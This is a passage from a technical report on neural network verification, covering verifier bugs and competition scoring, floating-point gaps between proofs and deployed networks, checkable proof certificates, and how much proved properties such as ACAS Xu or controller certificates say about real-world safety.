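α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, and the bug was in its code for average pooling. This operation slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside with their average. The code was correct only if the window moved by exactly its own width at each step. For other step sizes, it returned unsound bounds without a warning. The library's developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their program interacts with a commercial solver, but they have not found the exact cause.

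Two verifiers can agree on a wrong answer if they share a bug. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN shared this one, so anyone who used NeuralSAT to check α,β-CROWN on these networks would have seen two "verified" answers and no sign of the bug.

Passing the test is also weak evidence of soundness. PyRAT gave no false answers, but it left every planted property it could handle undecided. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not support the vision transformers, on which the older version of Marabou failed most often.

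Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark instead takes its known answers from 3-SAT formulas. He generated 100 random formulas, half satisfiable, and encoded each as a network with a single hidden layer. The inputs lie between 0 and 1 and represent the variables' truth values. One part of the network evaluates the formula, and the other gives a positive output if any input is a fraction. The specification excludes such inputs, so a counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In the 2026 competition, 10 of the 13 tools received no penalty on this benchmark. CORA received 1, SuperSimple 14 and Agate 42.

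Developers can also test bounds without knowing whether a property holds. The ACT verifier runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the network's values lie within the computed bounds. In the max network, for example, the input (1, 0) gives the ReLU an input of 1. If a program had computed an upper bound of 0.9 for this value, running the network on (1, 0) would expose the error.

### Wrong answers in the competition

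The competition's organisers publish the number of incorrect results for each tool. The table gives these counts for the main track, with a dash for tools that did not compete in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues scored that year's results twice, first requiring counterexamples to violate the property exactly and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
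|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Vibecheck, Bright and n2v, which were not in the 2025 competition, had no incorrect results in 2026.

The organisers' heading for these figures is "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The figures therefore include both false proofs and correctly reported violations for which the tool failed to supply a valid counterexample. The second kind probably accounts for most of Agate's 955. Its developer says that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, and Agate received no credit for any refutation. On the sentence classifiers, it collected 661 penalties, close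 to the 662 properties that α,β-CROWN refuted there.

NeuralSAT and nnenum also received most of their penalties on the sentence classifiers, 86 and 54 respectively. The published totals do not show how many of those penalties were for false proofs.

α,β-CROWN's one penalty came from a new version of the planted-counterexample test, with 60 properties of two networks. It answered the other 59 correctly, proving 14 properties and refuting 45. Because of that penalty, it still scored lower on this benchmark than Vibecheck, which answered only 53 but made no errors.

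The counts can also leave out false proofs. If a tool "proves" a false property and no other tool produces a counterexample, the false proof earns full points. Ladner and colleagues plan to look into using known answers as the ground truth on benchmarks that have them. In the longer term, they want tools to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

### Counterexamples near the boundary

The 2025 count of incorrect results was 62 under the exact rule for valid counterexamples and 495 with the tolerance. For each of the five affected tools, the number of incorrect results rose by exactly as much as the number of correctly verified properties fell. A change of one millionth in the rule therefore reclassified 433 "verified" answers as wrong.

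Kaulen and colleagues allowed the tolerance because the same counterexample can produce different outputs on different hardware. A tool may compute a margin just below zero for an input, while the organisers' machine computes a margin just above zero for the same input. Under the exact rule, the tool then loses points for a counterexample that may be real.

However, a tolerance changes the property being checked. For the max network, the claim "f is below 1.00005" is true because f never exceeds 1. But if outputs within 0.0001 of the threshold count as violations, the input (1, 0) becomes a counterexample, because f equals 1 there. One tool can then prove the original claim while another refutes the altered one, and the organisers may accept both answers as correct.

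For 2026, the organisers fixed a reference program for running the networks and introduced separate rules for inputs and outputs. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The score then depends on the output that the reference program computes:

- If it violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points, and any tool that answered "verified" receives a penalty.
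- If it violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but nobody receives a penalty for answering "verified".
- Otherwise, the counterexample counts as incorrect.

Under the new rule, a tool that proves a true property no longer risks a penalty because of a near miss, but contradictory answers can still both earn points. This appears to have happened in an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 properties, where α,β-CROWN verified 34 and Vibecheck refuted 17. Those add up to 51, so at least one property received both answers, and neither tool was penalised. The tolerance is the most likely explanation.

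The reference program ensures that everyone gets the same result for the same input, but it can't establish which answer is mathematically correct, because it rounds numbers too.

### The network that actually runs

Even a perfect proof about the exact network may not apply to the network in use. Verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but almost every deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding depends on the precision and the order of the operations. Consider

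2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value of (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1. Single precision has 24 significant binary digits, so it can store 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 and the next even number but not the odd number between them. Adding 1 therefore gives 2²⁴ again, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. Double precision gives 1, and so does single precision if the computer subtracts first, as in (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1.

A neuron's weighted sum is a long addition of this kind. The order of the terms depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs that the system handles at once. Parallel hardware may also change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore describe the deployed network's output as the set of all results that the system could produce for the same input. They call a verifier practically sound if its "verified" answer holds for every result in this set.

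Outward rounding doesn't guarantee that a verifier's interval contains the value the deployed network computes. Suppose the verifier uses single precision and subtracts first. Each step is exact, so its interval for the sum contains only the exact value, 1. If the network adds first, it outputs 0, which is outside the interval.

Szász and colleagues prove that this problem can arise in any deployment that may add numbers in every possible order, using standard floating-point arithmetic with a fixed rounding mode. For some list of numbers and some order of addition in the verifier, the verifier's interval leaves out an output the deployment could produce. The result also covers CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotope methods, because for a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it.

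The verifier avoids the problem if it uses the deployed network's order of operations and precision. In the example, it would first compute 2²⁴ + 1. Outward rounding gives an interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves the interval from 0 to 2. This contains both the exact answer, 1, and the deployed network's answer, 0.

When the order can vary, the verifier must use the order that gives the lowest possible output for a safe lower bound, and the one that gives the highest for a safe upper bound. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always find the lowest output. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard but have not proved it.

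### Testing verifiers on deployment-sensitive networks

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues made modified versions of an MNIST classifier that work normally under some numerical conditions and misclassify almost every image under others. They classify 98.11% of test images correctly in the normal state and 0.11% in the other. On the same graphics processor with the same library, one version failed when it received images one at a time and worked when it received them in batches of ten.

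A practically sound verifier should not certify any image for these networks. The test covered eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images.

| What changes the network's behaviour | Configurations that wrongly certified images |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, with many orders causing errors | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, with fewer orders causing errors | 6 of 10 |
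| Order of addition, with very few orders causing errors | 10 of 10 |

No verifier was sound in every setting. Only DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono passed the third test. Szász and colleagues attribute these passes to luck, since the theory doesn't guarantee them, and suggest that the tools may have passed because they compute wider intervals.

The fourth test is weaker evidence of practical risk than the others. Its network never failed in the eight environments where the researchers ran it, so the verifiers missed a possible failure rather than an observed one. The researchers still count this as a verifier error because it is very hard to predict which orders a complex system might use.

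These networks are artificial, and the experiment does not measure how often proofs fail for untampered networks. For an untampered network, the main risk is a margin so small that ordinary rounding can change its sign, as in the MIPVerify attack. A network from an untrusted supplier is a more serious concern because its numerical errors may be deliberate and may be large.

### Making the proof cover the deployed network

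Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. They expect any such verifier to need strong assumptions about the system that runs the network.

One option is to fix the order of execution. If the deployed system always performs the same operations in the same order, and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules, bound propagation is practically sound. The proof then applies only to that system. A new processor, a library update or a different batch size could change the order, in which case the user would have to verify the network again.

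Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total does not exceed the largest number the system can store. Multiplications still require rounding, but the rounding error has a known limit. Jia and Rinard also recommend fixed-point networks. The verifier must then check the fixed-point network itself, because converting a floating-point network changes the function it computes.

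A verifier could also keep floating-point arithmetic and add a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error. For a sum of n numbers, a standard result limits the error to

(n − 1) · r · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|),

where r is the largest relative error of a single addition, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. The formula holds for every order of addition, so the verifier does not need to find the worst one. It can widen each neuron's interval by this amount before passing it to the next layer.

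For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the formula gives a limit of about 4. Widening the interval that contained only 1 by this amount on each side gives an interval from −3 to 5, which includes the deployed answer, 0. A network that depends on such large numbers gets very wide intervals, so the verifier is likely to answer "unknown" instead of "verified". For a more typical sum of 784 numbers whose absolute values add up to 40, the limit is about 0.002.

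Such a margin makes it harder to prove properties that hold only narrowly, especially in deep networks, where later layers can amplify the added width. The verifier also has to account for the precision and type of algorithm that the deployed system uses. For example, some libraries compute convolutions with the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors and so needs a different formula.

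## Can a verifier's answer be checked independently?

A "falsified" answer is easy to check because it comes with an input that anyone can run through the network, whereas a "verified" answer usually comes with no evidence. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer draw this contrast in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* and point out that verifiers can exceed 20,000 lines of code, where bugs are inevitable.

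In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) considers it close to infeasible to prove a verifier's own code correct, because a mature verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms. The developers of SMT solvers had the same problem and decided to check each answer instead. The solver writes a proof certificate, a record of why the property holds, and a much simpler program, the proof checker, checks it. A bug in the solver can then cause a false "verified" only if the faulty proof also passes the checker.

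### What the proof of a branch-and-bound run contains

The proof of a "verified" answer needs the tree of splits and, for each final case (a leaf of the tree), a reason it contains no counterexample. The max network is small enough to write out a complete proof. Its output is f = x₂ + y, where y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The property is "f is below 1.2", so a counterexample would need x₂ + y ≥ 1.2, or 5x₂ + 5y ≥ 6 with whole-number coefficients.

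The tree has one split, on the sign of x₁ − x₂. In the leaf where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs its input unchanged, so y = x₁ − x₂. The table lists three inequalities that any counterexample in this leaf would have to satisfy.

| Inequality | Reason | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5x₂ − 5y ≤ −6 | The output violates the property | 1 | −5x₂ − 5y ≤ −6 |
| y + x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 | The ReLU is on in this leaf | 5 | 5y + 5x₂ − 5x₁ ≤ 0 |
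| x₁ ≤ 1 | The input lies in the square | 5 | 5x₁ ≤ 5 |

Adding the inequalities in the last column cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −1. This is false, so no point satisfies all three inequalities and the leaf contains no counterexample. The multipliers must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

In the other leaf the ReLU outputs 0. The second row becomes y ≤ 0, the third becomes x₂ ≤ 1, and the same multipliers again give 0 ≤ −1.

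Without the split, no multipliers would work. The triangle relaxation allows x₁ = x₂ = 1 with y = 0.5, where f is 1.5. All the relaxed inequalities hold at this point, so adding non-negative multiples of them cannot produce a false statement.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are multipliers that prove it. Every leaf that a linear program can close therefore has such a proof.

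The checker must also confirm that the leaves cover the whole input set. At each split, it checks that the two children are the "on" and "off" cases of the same ReLU and that this ReLU is in the network. If a bug made the verifier skip a branch, the tree would be missing a child and the checker would reject the proof.

### Cheap leaves, but many of them

The verifier has to solve an optimisation problem to find the multipliers, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives a procedure that rejects a certificate if any multiplier is negative, the variables don't cancel, or the number left on the right-hand side is not negative. The paper also proves that a leaf never needs more inequalities than the number of variables plus one. The example has three variables, so four inequalities would always be enough,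 and in this case three were enough.

The calculation is short enough for the checker to use exact rational arithmetic, which stores each number as a ratio of two whole numbers. Sums and products of these ratios are also ratios of whole numbers, so nothing needs rounding. The verifier can still search in fast floating-point arithmetic. Rounding errors in its multipliers may cause the checker to reject a proof of a true property, but they will not cause it to accept a false contradiction.

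The difficulty is that the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that recording a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. A counterexample is always short, but a more compact proof format could give every true property a proof of polynomial length only if NP equals coNP, which is a major open question in complexity theory.

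### Proofs from Marabou

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, a verifier that combines the simplex method with case splitting. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce proofs.

Marabou writes the network's linear steps as equations and stores a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The proof of a leaf contains one multiplier per equation, which may be negative because an equation stays true when multiplied by any number. The checker adds up the equations and uses the bounds to find the largest value the sum could take. In one of the paper's examples, the equations combine to

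−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b = 0,

where x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1 and b is at least 0. The left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can never equal 0. This format also tolerates small errors in the multipliers, since a sum that is at most −1.99 cannot equal 0 either.

A verifier may tighten its bounds many thousands of times in a run, and many of these steps are not needed for the final contradiction. Storing a proof of each step would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound, and update a list whenever the corresponding bound improves.

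Some bound tightenings follow from the ReLU's definition, not from the linear equations alone. For example, if a ReLU's input is at most 0, its output must be 0. The proof records each such step as a lemma with the rule that justifies it, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

In tests on the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with four properties each, Marabou proved 113 of the 180 properties. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per proved property. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 properties. The SMT solver cvc5 then confirmed, in under 20 seconds per leaf, that none of these contained a counterexample, so Marabou's answers were correct even though some of its proofs had errors.

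Producing proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them was faster than the original runs. The researchers had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, and the 5.7% does not include any slowdown from doing so. Marabou also simplified each problem before it started recording the proof, so checking the proof could not catch errors made at that stage.

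### A checker with its own proof

The first checker was an ordinary C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so it could have its own bugs and rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with a checker written in Imandra, a system that calculates with exact numbers and lets people both run a program and prove theorems about it.

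Desmartin and colleagues' central theorem is that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the original problem has no counterexample. The proof follows the structure of the tree. For a leaf, it needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, which is that a system with a solution cannot also have multipliers that lead to a contradiction. For a split, they prove that any solution of the parent is also a solution of one of its children. A user still has to trust Imandra, but no longer has to trust the checker's C++ code.

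The comparison of the two checkers used proofs from two small benchmarks. One has a network that predicts collisions between vehicles on curved paths, and the other has a network that steers a robot. All times are averages per property.

| Network | ReLUs | Proofs | Marabou's run | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
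| Robot controller | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The Imandra checker took more than four times as long to check the proofs as Marabou took to find them, and hundreds to thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this partly to exact arithmetic and partly to their use of simple lists, which faster data structures could replace. They included only proofs smaller than 5 MB and switched off the tightening steps that need lemmas. The strongest guarantee so far therefore applies to networks with at most 137 ReLUs, less than half the number in an ACAS Xu network.

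### Making proofs smaller

Lemmas take up much of a Marabou proof because the verifier records them as it finds them, before determining whether the proof will use them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how to remove the unnecessary ones while the verifier is still running.

Whenever Marabou closes a leaf, a program that removes unneeded lemmas finds the bounds that the contradiction uses. These are the upper bounds of variables with positive coefficients and the lower bounds of variables with negative coefficients. If a lemma supplied one of these bounds, the program keeps that lemma and the earlier lemmas it relied on. It can delete all other lemmas.

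A proof can also use a lemma without needing it. In an example from the paper, a leaf's equations combine to

−f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y = 0.

The three ReLU outputs f₁, f₂ and f₃ are at least 0, the network's output y is at most −1, and a lemma shows that b₃ is at most 0, so the left-hand side is at most −2. Without the lemma, we use the original bound, b₃ ≤ 1, and the left-hand side is at most −1. It still cannot equal 0, so this leaf does not need the lemma. The paper gives two procedures for finding a smaller set of lemmas that still proves each contradiction.

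On average, the better procedure made proofs 37% to 82% smaller, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The procedure doesn't reduce the number of leaves, and the proof must contain a contradiction for each one, so a run with millions of leaves still produces millions of small proofs.

### Do the fastest verifiers produce proofs?

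Marabou's proofs come from the simplex method, but the leading verifiers use bound propagation on graphics processors. In principle, bound propagation produces the same kind of evidence. On the unsplit square, the backward pass proves that the max network's output is below 1.6. We can rewrite that calculation as a sum of four inequalities:

| Inequality | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −5x₂ − 5y ≤ −8 | The output violates the property | 2 |
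| 2y − x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | The ReLU's upper line | 5 |
| x₁ ≤ 1 | The input box | 5 |
| x₂ ≤ 1 | The input box | 5 |

The sum is again 0 ≤ −1. In β-CROWN, each β is the multiplier of a split constraint. Gokavarapu argues more generally that verifiers already compute these quantities and could export them as fractions for an exact checker.

For a deeper network, the proof must also justify every bound it uses on a hidden neuron, because the upper line is valid only if the neuron's bounds l and u are valid. If the verifier adds cutting planes or calls a mixed-integer solver, the proof must justify those steps too.

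The volume of data is another obstacle. On the Base network, which has 3,172 ReLUs, β-CROWN with its better splitting rule needed about 208,000 branches per property. Storing one four-byte number per ReLU for each final case would take more than a gigabyte per property. Storing only which neuron the verifier split at each step would take less than a megabyte, but the checker would then have to find the multipliers itself.

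Duong and colleagues have studied how to generate and check such proofs. They also develop NeuralSAT, which uses bound propagation on graphics processors. But these tools do not yet normally output proofs. Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 competition reproduces the developers' descriptions of all 13 tools that took part, which did not include Marabou. None of the descriptions mentions writing a proof for a "verified" answer.

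### Vibecheck and code that nobody may have read

The question of proofs is more pressing for Vibecheck, which came second on both tracks of that competition. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, call it "vibe-coded". Vibe coding means telling an AI agent what you want and judging the program mainly by how it behaves, often without reading all the code. They say they built Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

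Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, optimised slopes like those of α-CROWN, and its own branch and bound on graphics processors. The developers describe this last part as "(maybe new)". Any of these parts could contain an error that makes a bound slightly too high.

The competition gives no sign that Vibecheck is less reliable than other tools. It received no penalties, while nnenum, which Wehbe and Bak also entered, received 58. Bak first published nnenum in 2021, years before such coding agents existed.

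The organisers could test each of Vibecheck's counterexamples by running the network on it. But for most of the 1,947 properties that Vibecheck verified on the main track, the main outside evidence that Vibecheck was right is that no other tool produced a valid counterexample.

Past results are also weaker evidence of a verifier's reliability when its code changes quickly. If an AI agent rewrites part of the program, the new version may contain errors that the old one did not, and the developers have to test it again. A checker examines the proof behind each answer, so its result doesn't depend on who wrote the verifier or how recently it changed. People could then focus their review on the checker, which is a much smaller program.

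### The plan to require proofs

Ladner and colleagues state that a longer-term goal of the competition is to require proofs for "verified" answers. At present, a false "verified" answer can earn full points if nobody finds a counterexample. If proofs were required, the organisers could reject such an answer without knowing whether the property is true.

The organisers have not set a date for the rule, which would need a good deal of preparation. The tools split and relax networks in different ways, so a common proof format would need a checkable rule for each kind of step. The organisers would also have to pay for the checking. One benchmark allows a tool at most six hours, and checking six hours of successful runs would take more than a day if the checker were as slow relative to the tool as the Imandra checker is relative to Marabou. A faster checker or a limit on proof size would help,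 although a limit would put tools that compute many loose bounds at a disadvantage to those that compute a few tight ones.

### What a checked proof does not cover

A checker starts from files that describe the network and the property, so it cannot detect when those files differ from what the user intended. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain several ways this can happen in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

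Another program usually translates the network into a format called ONNX before the verifier receives it, and the proof concerns the translated network. ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute, so two programs can read the same file differently. In 2024, Cordeiro and colleagues looked up convolution in the ONNX documentation and found a one-sentence description instead of a proper mathematical definition.

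The user writes the property in a separate file, in a language called VNN-LIB, and describes the counterexample instead of the desired behaviour. To prove "f is below 1.2", the user writes "f is at least 1.2". If the user forgets to reverse the condition, the verifier checks a different property. The files can also be long. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

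A typing error in such a file can make a proof worthless. For example, if one pixel's lower bound is higher than its upper bound, the input set is empty and contains no counterexample to any property. The verifier then correctly returns "verified", and the checker correctly accepts the proof.

Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, should prevent some of these problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, it has a formal grammar, stricter typing and ready-made parsers. With the older version, each tool's developers wrote their own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. A formal grammar still cannot detect a wrong number in a file with valid syntax.

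Errors can also occur before the data reach the network. Komendantskaya describes a controller that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The controller receives the distance and relative speed as numbers scaled to between −1 and 1, so a safety condition in metres must be converted the same way. A proof about the network does not show that the conversion in the property file matches the one in the car.

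Checking a certificate in exact arithmetic guards against rounding errors in the verifier, but not in the deployed network. The verifier can allow for the network's rounding by adding a margin to each neuron's weighted sum. The widened constraints are still linear inequalities, so the same kind of certificate works, but someone must show separately that the deployed system's rounding errors stay within the margin.

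## What does a proved property tell us about a network's safety?

Suppose a verifier has proved a property, an independent checker has accepted the proof, and the deployed network computes exactly the function that the proof describes. The proof still covers only one stated set of inputs and one stated condition on the output. Whether it makes anyone safer depends on how well that set matches the inputs the network will receive in use, and how well the condition rules out the harm people want to avoid.

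The ideal input set contains the inputs that a network will encounter in operation, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the data manifold. This set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so people approximate it with small regions around the examples in a dataset. Other specifications use ranges of physical quantities. The table shows four kinds of property from the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe.

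| Benchmark | Inputs that the proof covers | Condition on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Image robustness | Every image within a radius ε of one photograph | The label is the photograph's label |
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | Every aircraft state in one five-dimensional box | The advisory is not "clear of conflict" |
| safeNLP | Every vector in one 30-dimensional box | The class is "positive" |
| cersyve | Every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions | A safety certificate meets two conditions |

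### Images near one photograph

The vision transformer benchmark uses a radius of 1/255, which lets each colour value in the image move up or down by one of its 256 levels. A person could hardly tell the images in this box apart. The box doesn't contain a photograph of the same object taken from a slightly different position. Even for a handwritten digit, moving a white stroke sideways by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1, ten times what a radius of 0.1 allows.

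Proving a property for every image in a test set does not prove it for a new image, but the results can be used to estimate how often it can be proved for new images. α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for one of the networks trained for radius 2/255. With 95% confidence, the chance of certifying a new image in the same way is between about 65% and 67%. This estimate holds only if new images keep coming from the same source as the test images and nobody tuned the network on the test images.

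A system could also run the verifier on each new image as it arrives. This can prove that the network gives all nearby images the same label, but not that the label is correct, because nobody has labelled the new image yet. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" would pass at any radius.

Extending a guarantee to a different source of data requires further assumptions. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, prove that if the average loss on the original data is R, the average loss on the new data is at most

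R + ρL.

ρ is an upper bound on the average distance the inputs have moved, and L is an upper bound on how fast the loss can change with the input. A verifier can help compute L, but someone has to supply ρ. The theorem also assumes that the relationship between inputs and correct answers has not changed. With R = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and L = 2, the limit on the average loss is 0.25. With L = 20 it is 2.05, which is useless because the loss in this setting never exceeds 1. Even a useful limit applies only to the average, so the network can still be badly wrong on individual inputs.

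Some benchmarks replace the box with more realistic changes. In MetaRoom, a camera moves or turns very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre, and the proposers compute the resulting range of each pixel from a detailed three-dimensional scan of the room. Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of a handwritten digit. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce from the chosen settings, but it covers real slanted handwriting only as far as the generator reproduces it.

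### Aircraft states

The ACAS Xu properties concern ranges of physical situations, so they don't depend on a sample of examples. Cordeiro and colleagues describe property 3 as saying that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

The formal version, from the Reluplex paper by Katz and colleagues, is narrower. The intruder must be between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost exactly in the opposite direction. The aircraft must be flying at 980 feet per second or faster, and the intruder at 960 or faster. The English sentence also describes an intruder 1,900 feet away, but the formal version excludes it.

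The proof rules out one of the five advisories throughout the box. It doesn't rule out a turn in the wrong direction, and it doesn't cover how quickly the pilot responds or what the network advises a few seconds later. So it doesn't show that the two aircraft cannot collide.

The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks but each of properties 5 to 10 on only one, which gives the 186 instances. The networks have therefore not all passed the same tests.

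### Boxes of sentence embeddings

The safeNLP benchmark comes from two datasets, one of questions about whether a chatbot is human and one of medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. A small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the embedding as positive or negative.

To build an input set, the proposers take one positive sentence and generate variants by changing characters and words and by asking a language model for complete rewordings. The input set is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all these variants. The drawing shows two dimensions instead of 30.

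```
r---------------+
|       r       |
|   n           r        p
|               |
+-------r-------+

r   a variant used to build the box
p   another wording with the same meaning
n   a sentence with a different meaning
```

A proof for this box covers all four variants marked r, but not the wording marked p, because nobody thought of that wording when building the box. The proof also covers n, so if n belongs to the negative class, the verifier has proved that the network misclassifies it.

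A "falsified" answer does not necessarily mean that the network fails on a real sentence. α,β-CROWN refuted more than half of these properties, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between the problem and its numerical encoding the embedding gap.

The paper that proposed the benchmark cites an EU law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a chatbot is only part of complying with that law, and a proof about the classifier that does this doesn't cover the chatbot's reply.

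### Certificates for controllers

The cersyve benchmark comes closest to a safety claim about a whole system. Its networks compute a safety certificate, a function h of the system's state. Suppose we call a state certified if h is at most 0 there. The verifier then has to prove two conditions:

- Constraint satisfaction: every certified state is safe.
- Forward invariance: from every certified state, the controller moves the system to another certified state.

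Together they imply that a system that starts in a certified state is safe at every later step.

For example, suppose a position x between −3 and 3 must stay within 2 units of zero, and the controller halves x at each step. The certificate h(x) = |x| − 1 meets both conditions because every position within 1 unit of zero is safe and moves closer to zero.

The proof guarantees safety only from certified states, even though the verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space. This certificate guarantees nothing for a system that starts at 1.5, because 1.5 is not a certified state. The constant function h(x) = 1 also meets both conditions, because it certifies no states. The user therefore needs to know which states are certified, not only that the proof succeeded.

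The proof also depends on a model of how the system moves, which the proposers build into the network the verifier receives. Suppose a gust of wind can add up to 0.6 to the real system's position at each step. From x = 1 the system can then move to 1.1, which is not a certified state. The proof is still correct for the model, but its conclusion no longer follows for the real system.

### Combining a network proof with a system proof

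Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, keep the network and its surroundings apart. They write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it and W is a model of the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the system, they look for a network property ψ and prove two statements:

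- N has property ψ.
- For any controller f with property ψ, the system W(S(f)) has property Φ.

A neural network verifier proves the statement about N. People prove the other statement in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument.

In their main example, a network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. At each step the network receives the latest sensor reading s₁ and the previous one s₀, and its output changes the car's sideways velocity. The verifier must prove that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

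|output + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25.

The output is therefore −2s₁ + s₀ + e, where e is less than 1.25 in size. We can now find the car's next position p₂ from its last two positions, p₁ and p₀. Without any change in velocity or wind, the car would move by p₁ − p₀ again, so

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + output + (change in wind).

Substituting the output leaves only errors and wind, because each sensor reading is the true position plus a sensor error:

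p₂ = −2(error in s₁) + (error in s₀) + e + (change in wind).

The size of p₂ is therefore less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. The car is still on the road, and the next sensor reading is within 3.25, so the network property applies again at the next step. By induction, the car never leaves the road.

The safety proof depends on the assumptions about the wind and the sensor as much as on the network property. If the wind can change by 1.2 per step, the calculation only limits the position to 3.2, and the next reading could be as high as 3.45. The verifier has proved nothing about the network's output for that reading, so the induction fails.

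Daggitt and colleagues write the network property in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for the verifier Marabou and for four theorem provers. This avoids errors from copying the property by hand. The theorem provers still accept the property as an assumption, so the user has to trust Vehicle and Marabou. Daggitt and colleagues expect theorem provers to be able to check the verifier's proofs in future.

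### A proof about a medical device

Daggitt and colleagues also apply the method to a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network property is that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose never exceeds a safe limit. A proof of about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq shows that, given this property, the concentration stays below the limit at all times, including between doses.

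The physical model treats the body as a single volume of blood, which the drug enters at one rate and leaves at another. In the specification that Vehicle exports, these rates are 4.5 and 3.5, the volume is 10 and the safe limit is 30. If there is no drug in the blood yet, the property allows a dose of up to about 723 units, which peaks at 30 in the model. In a patient who removes the drug half as fast, the same dose would peak at about 40. The proof holds for a wide range of rates, but the user has to enter each patient's correct rates and verify the network again with them.

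The proof also says nothing about curing the patient. A network that always chose a dose of zero would satisfy the property.

### Bounds that loosen at every step

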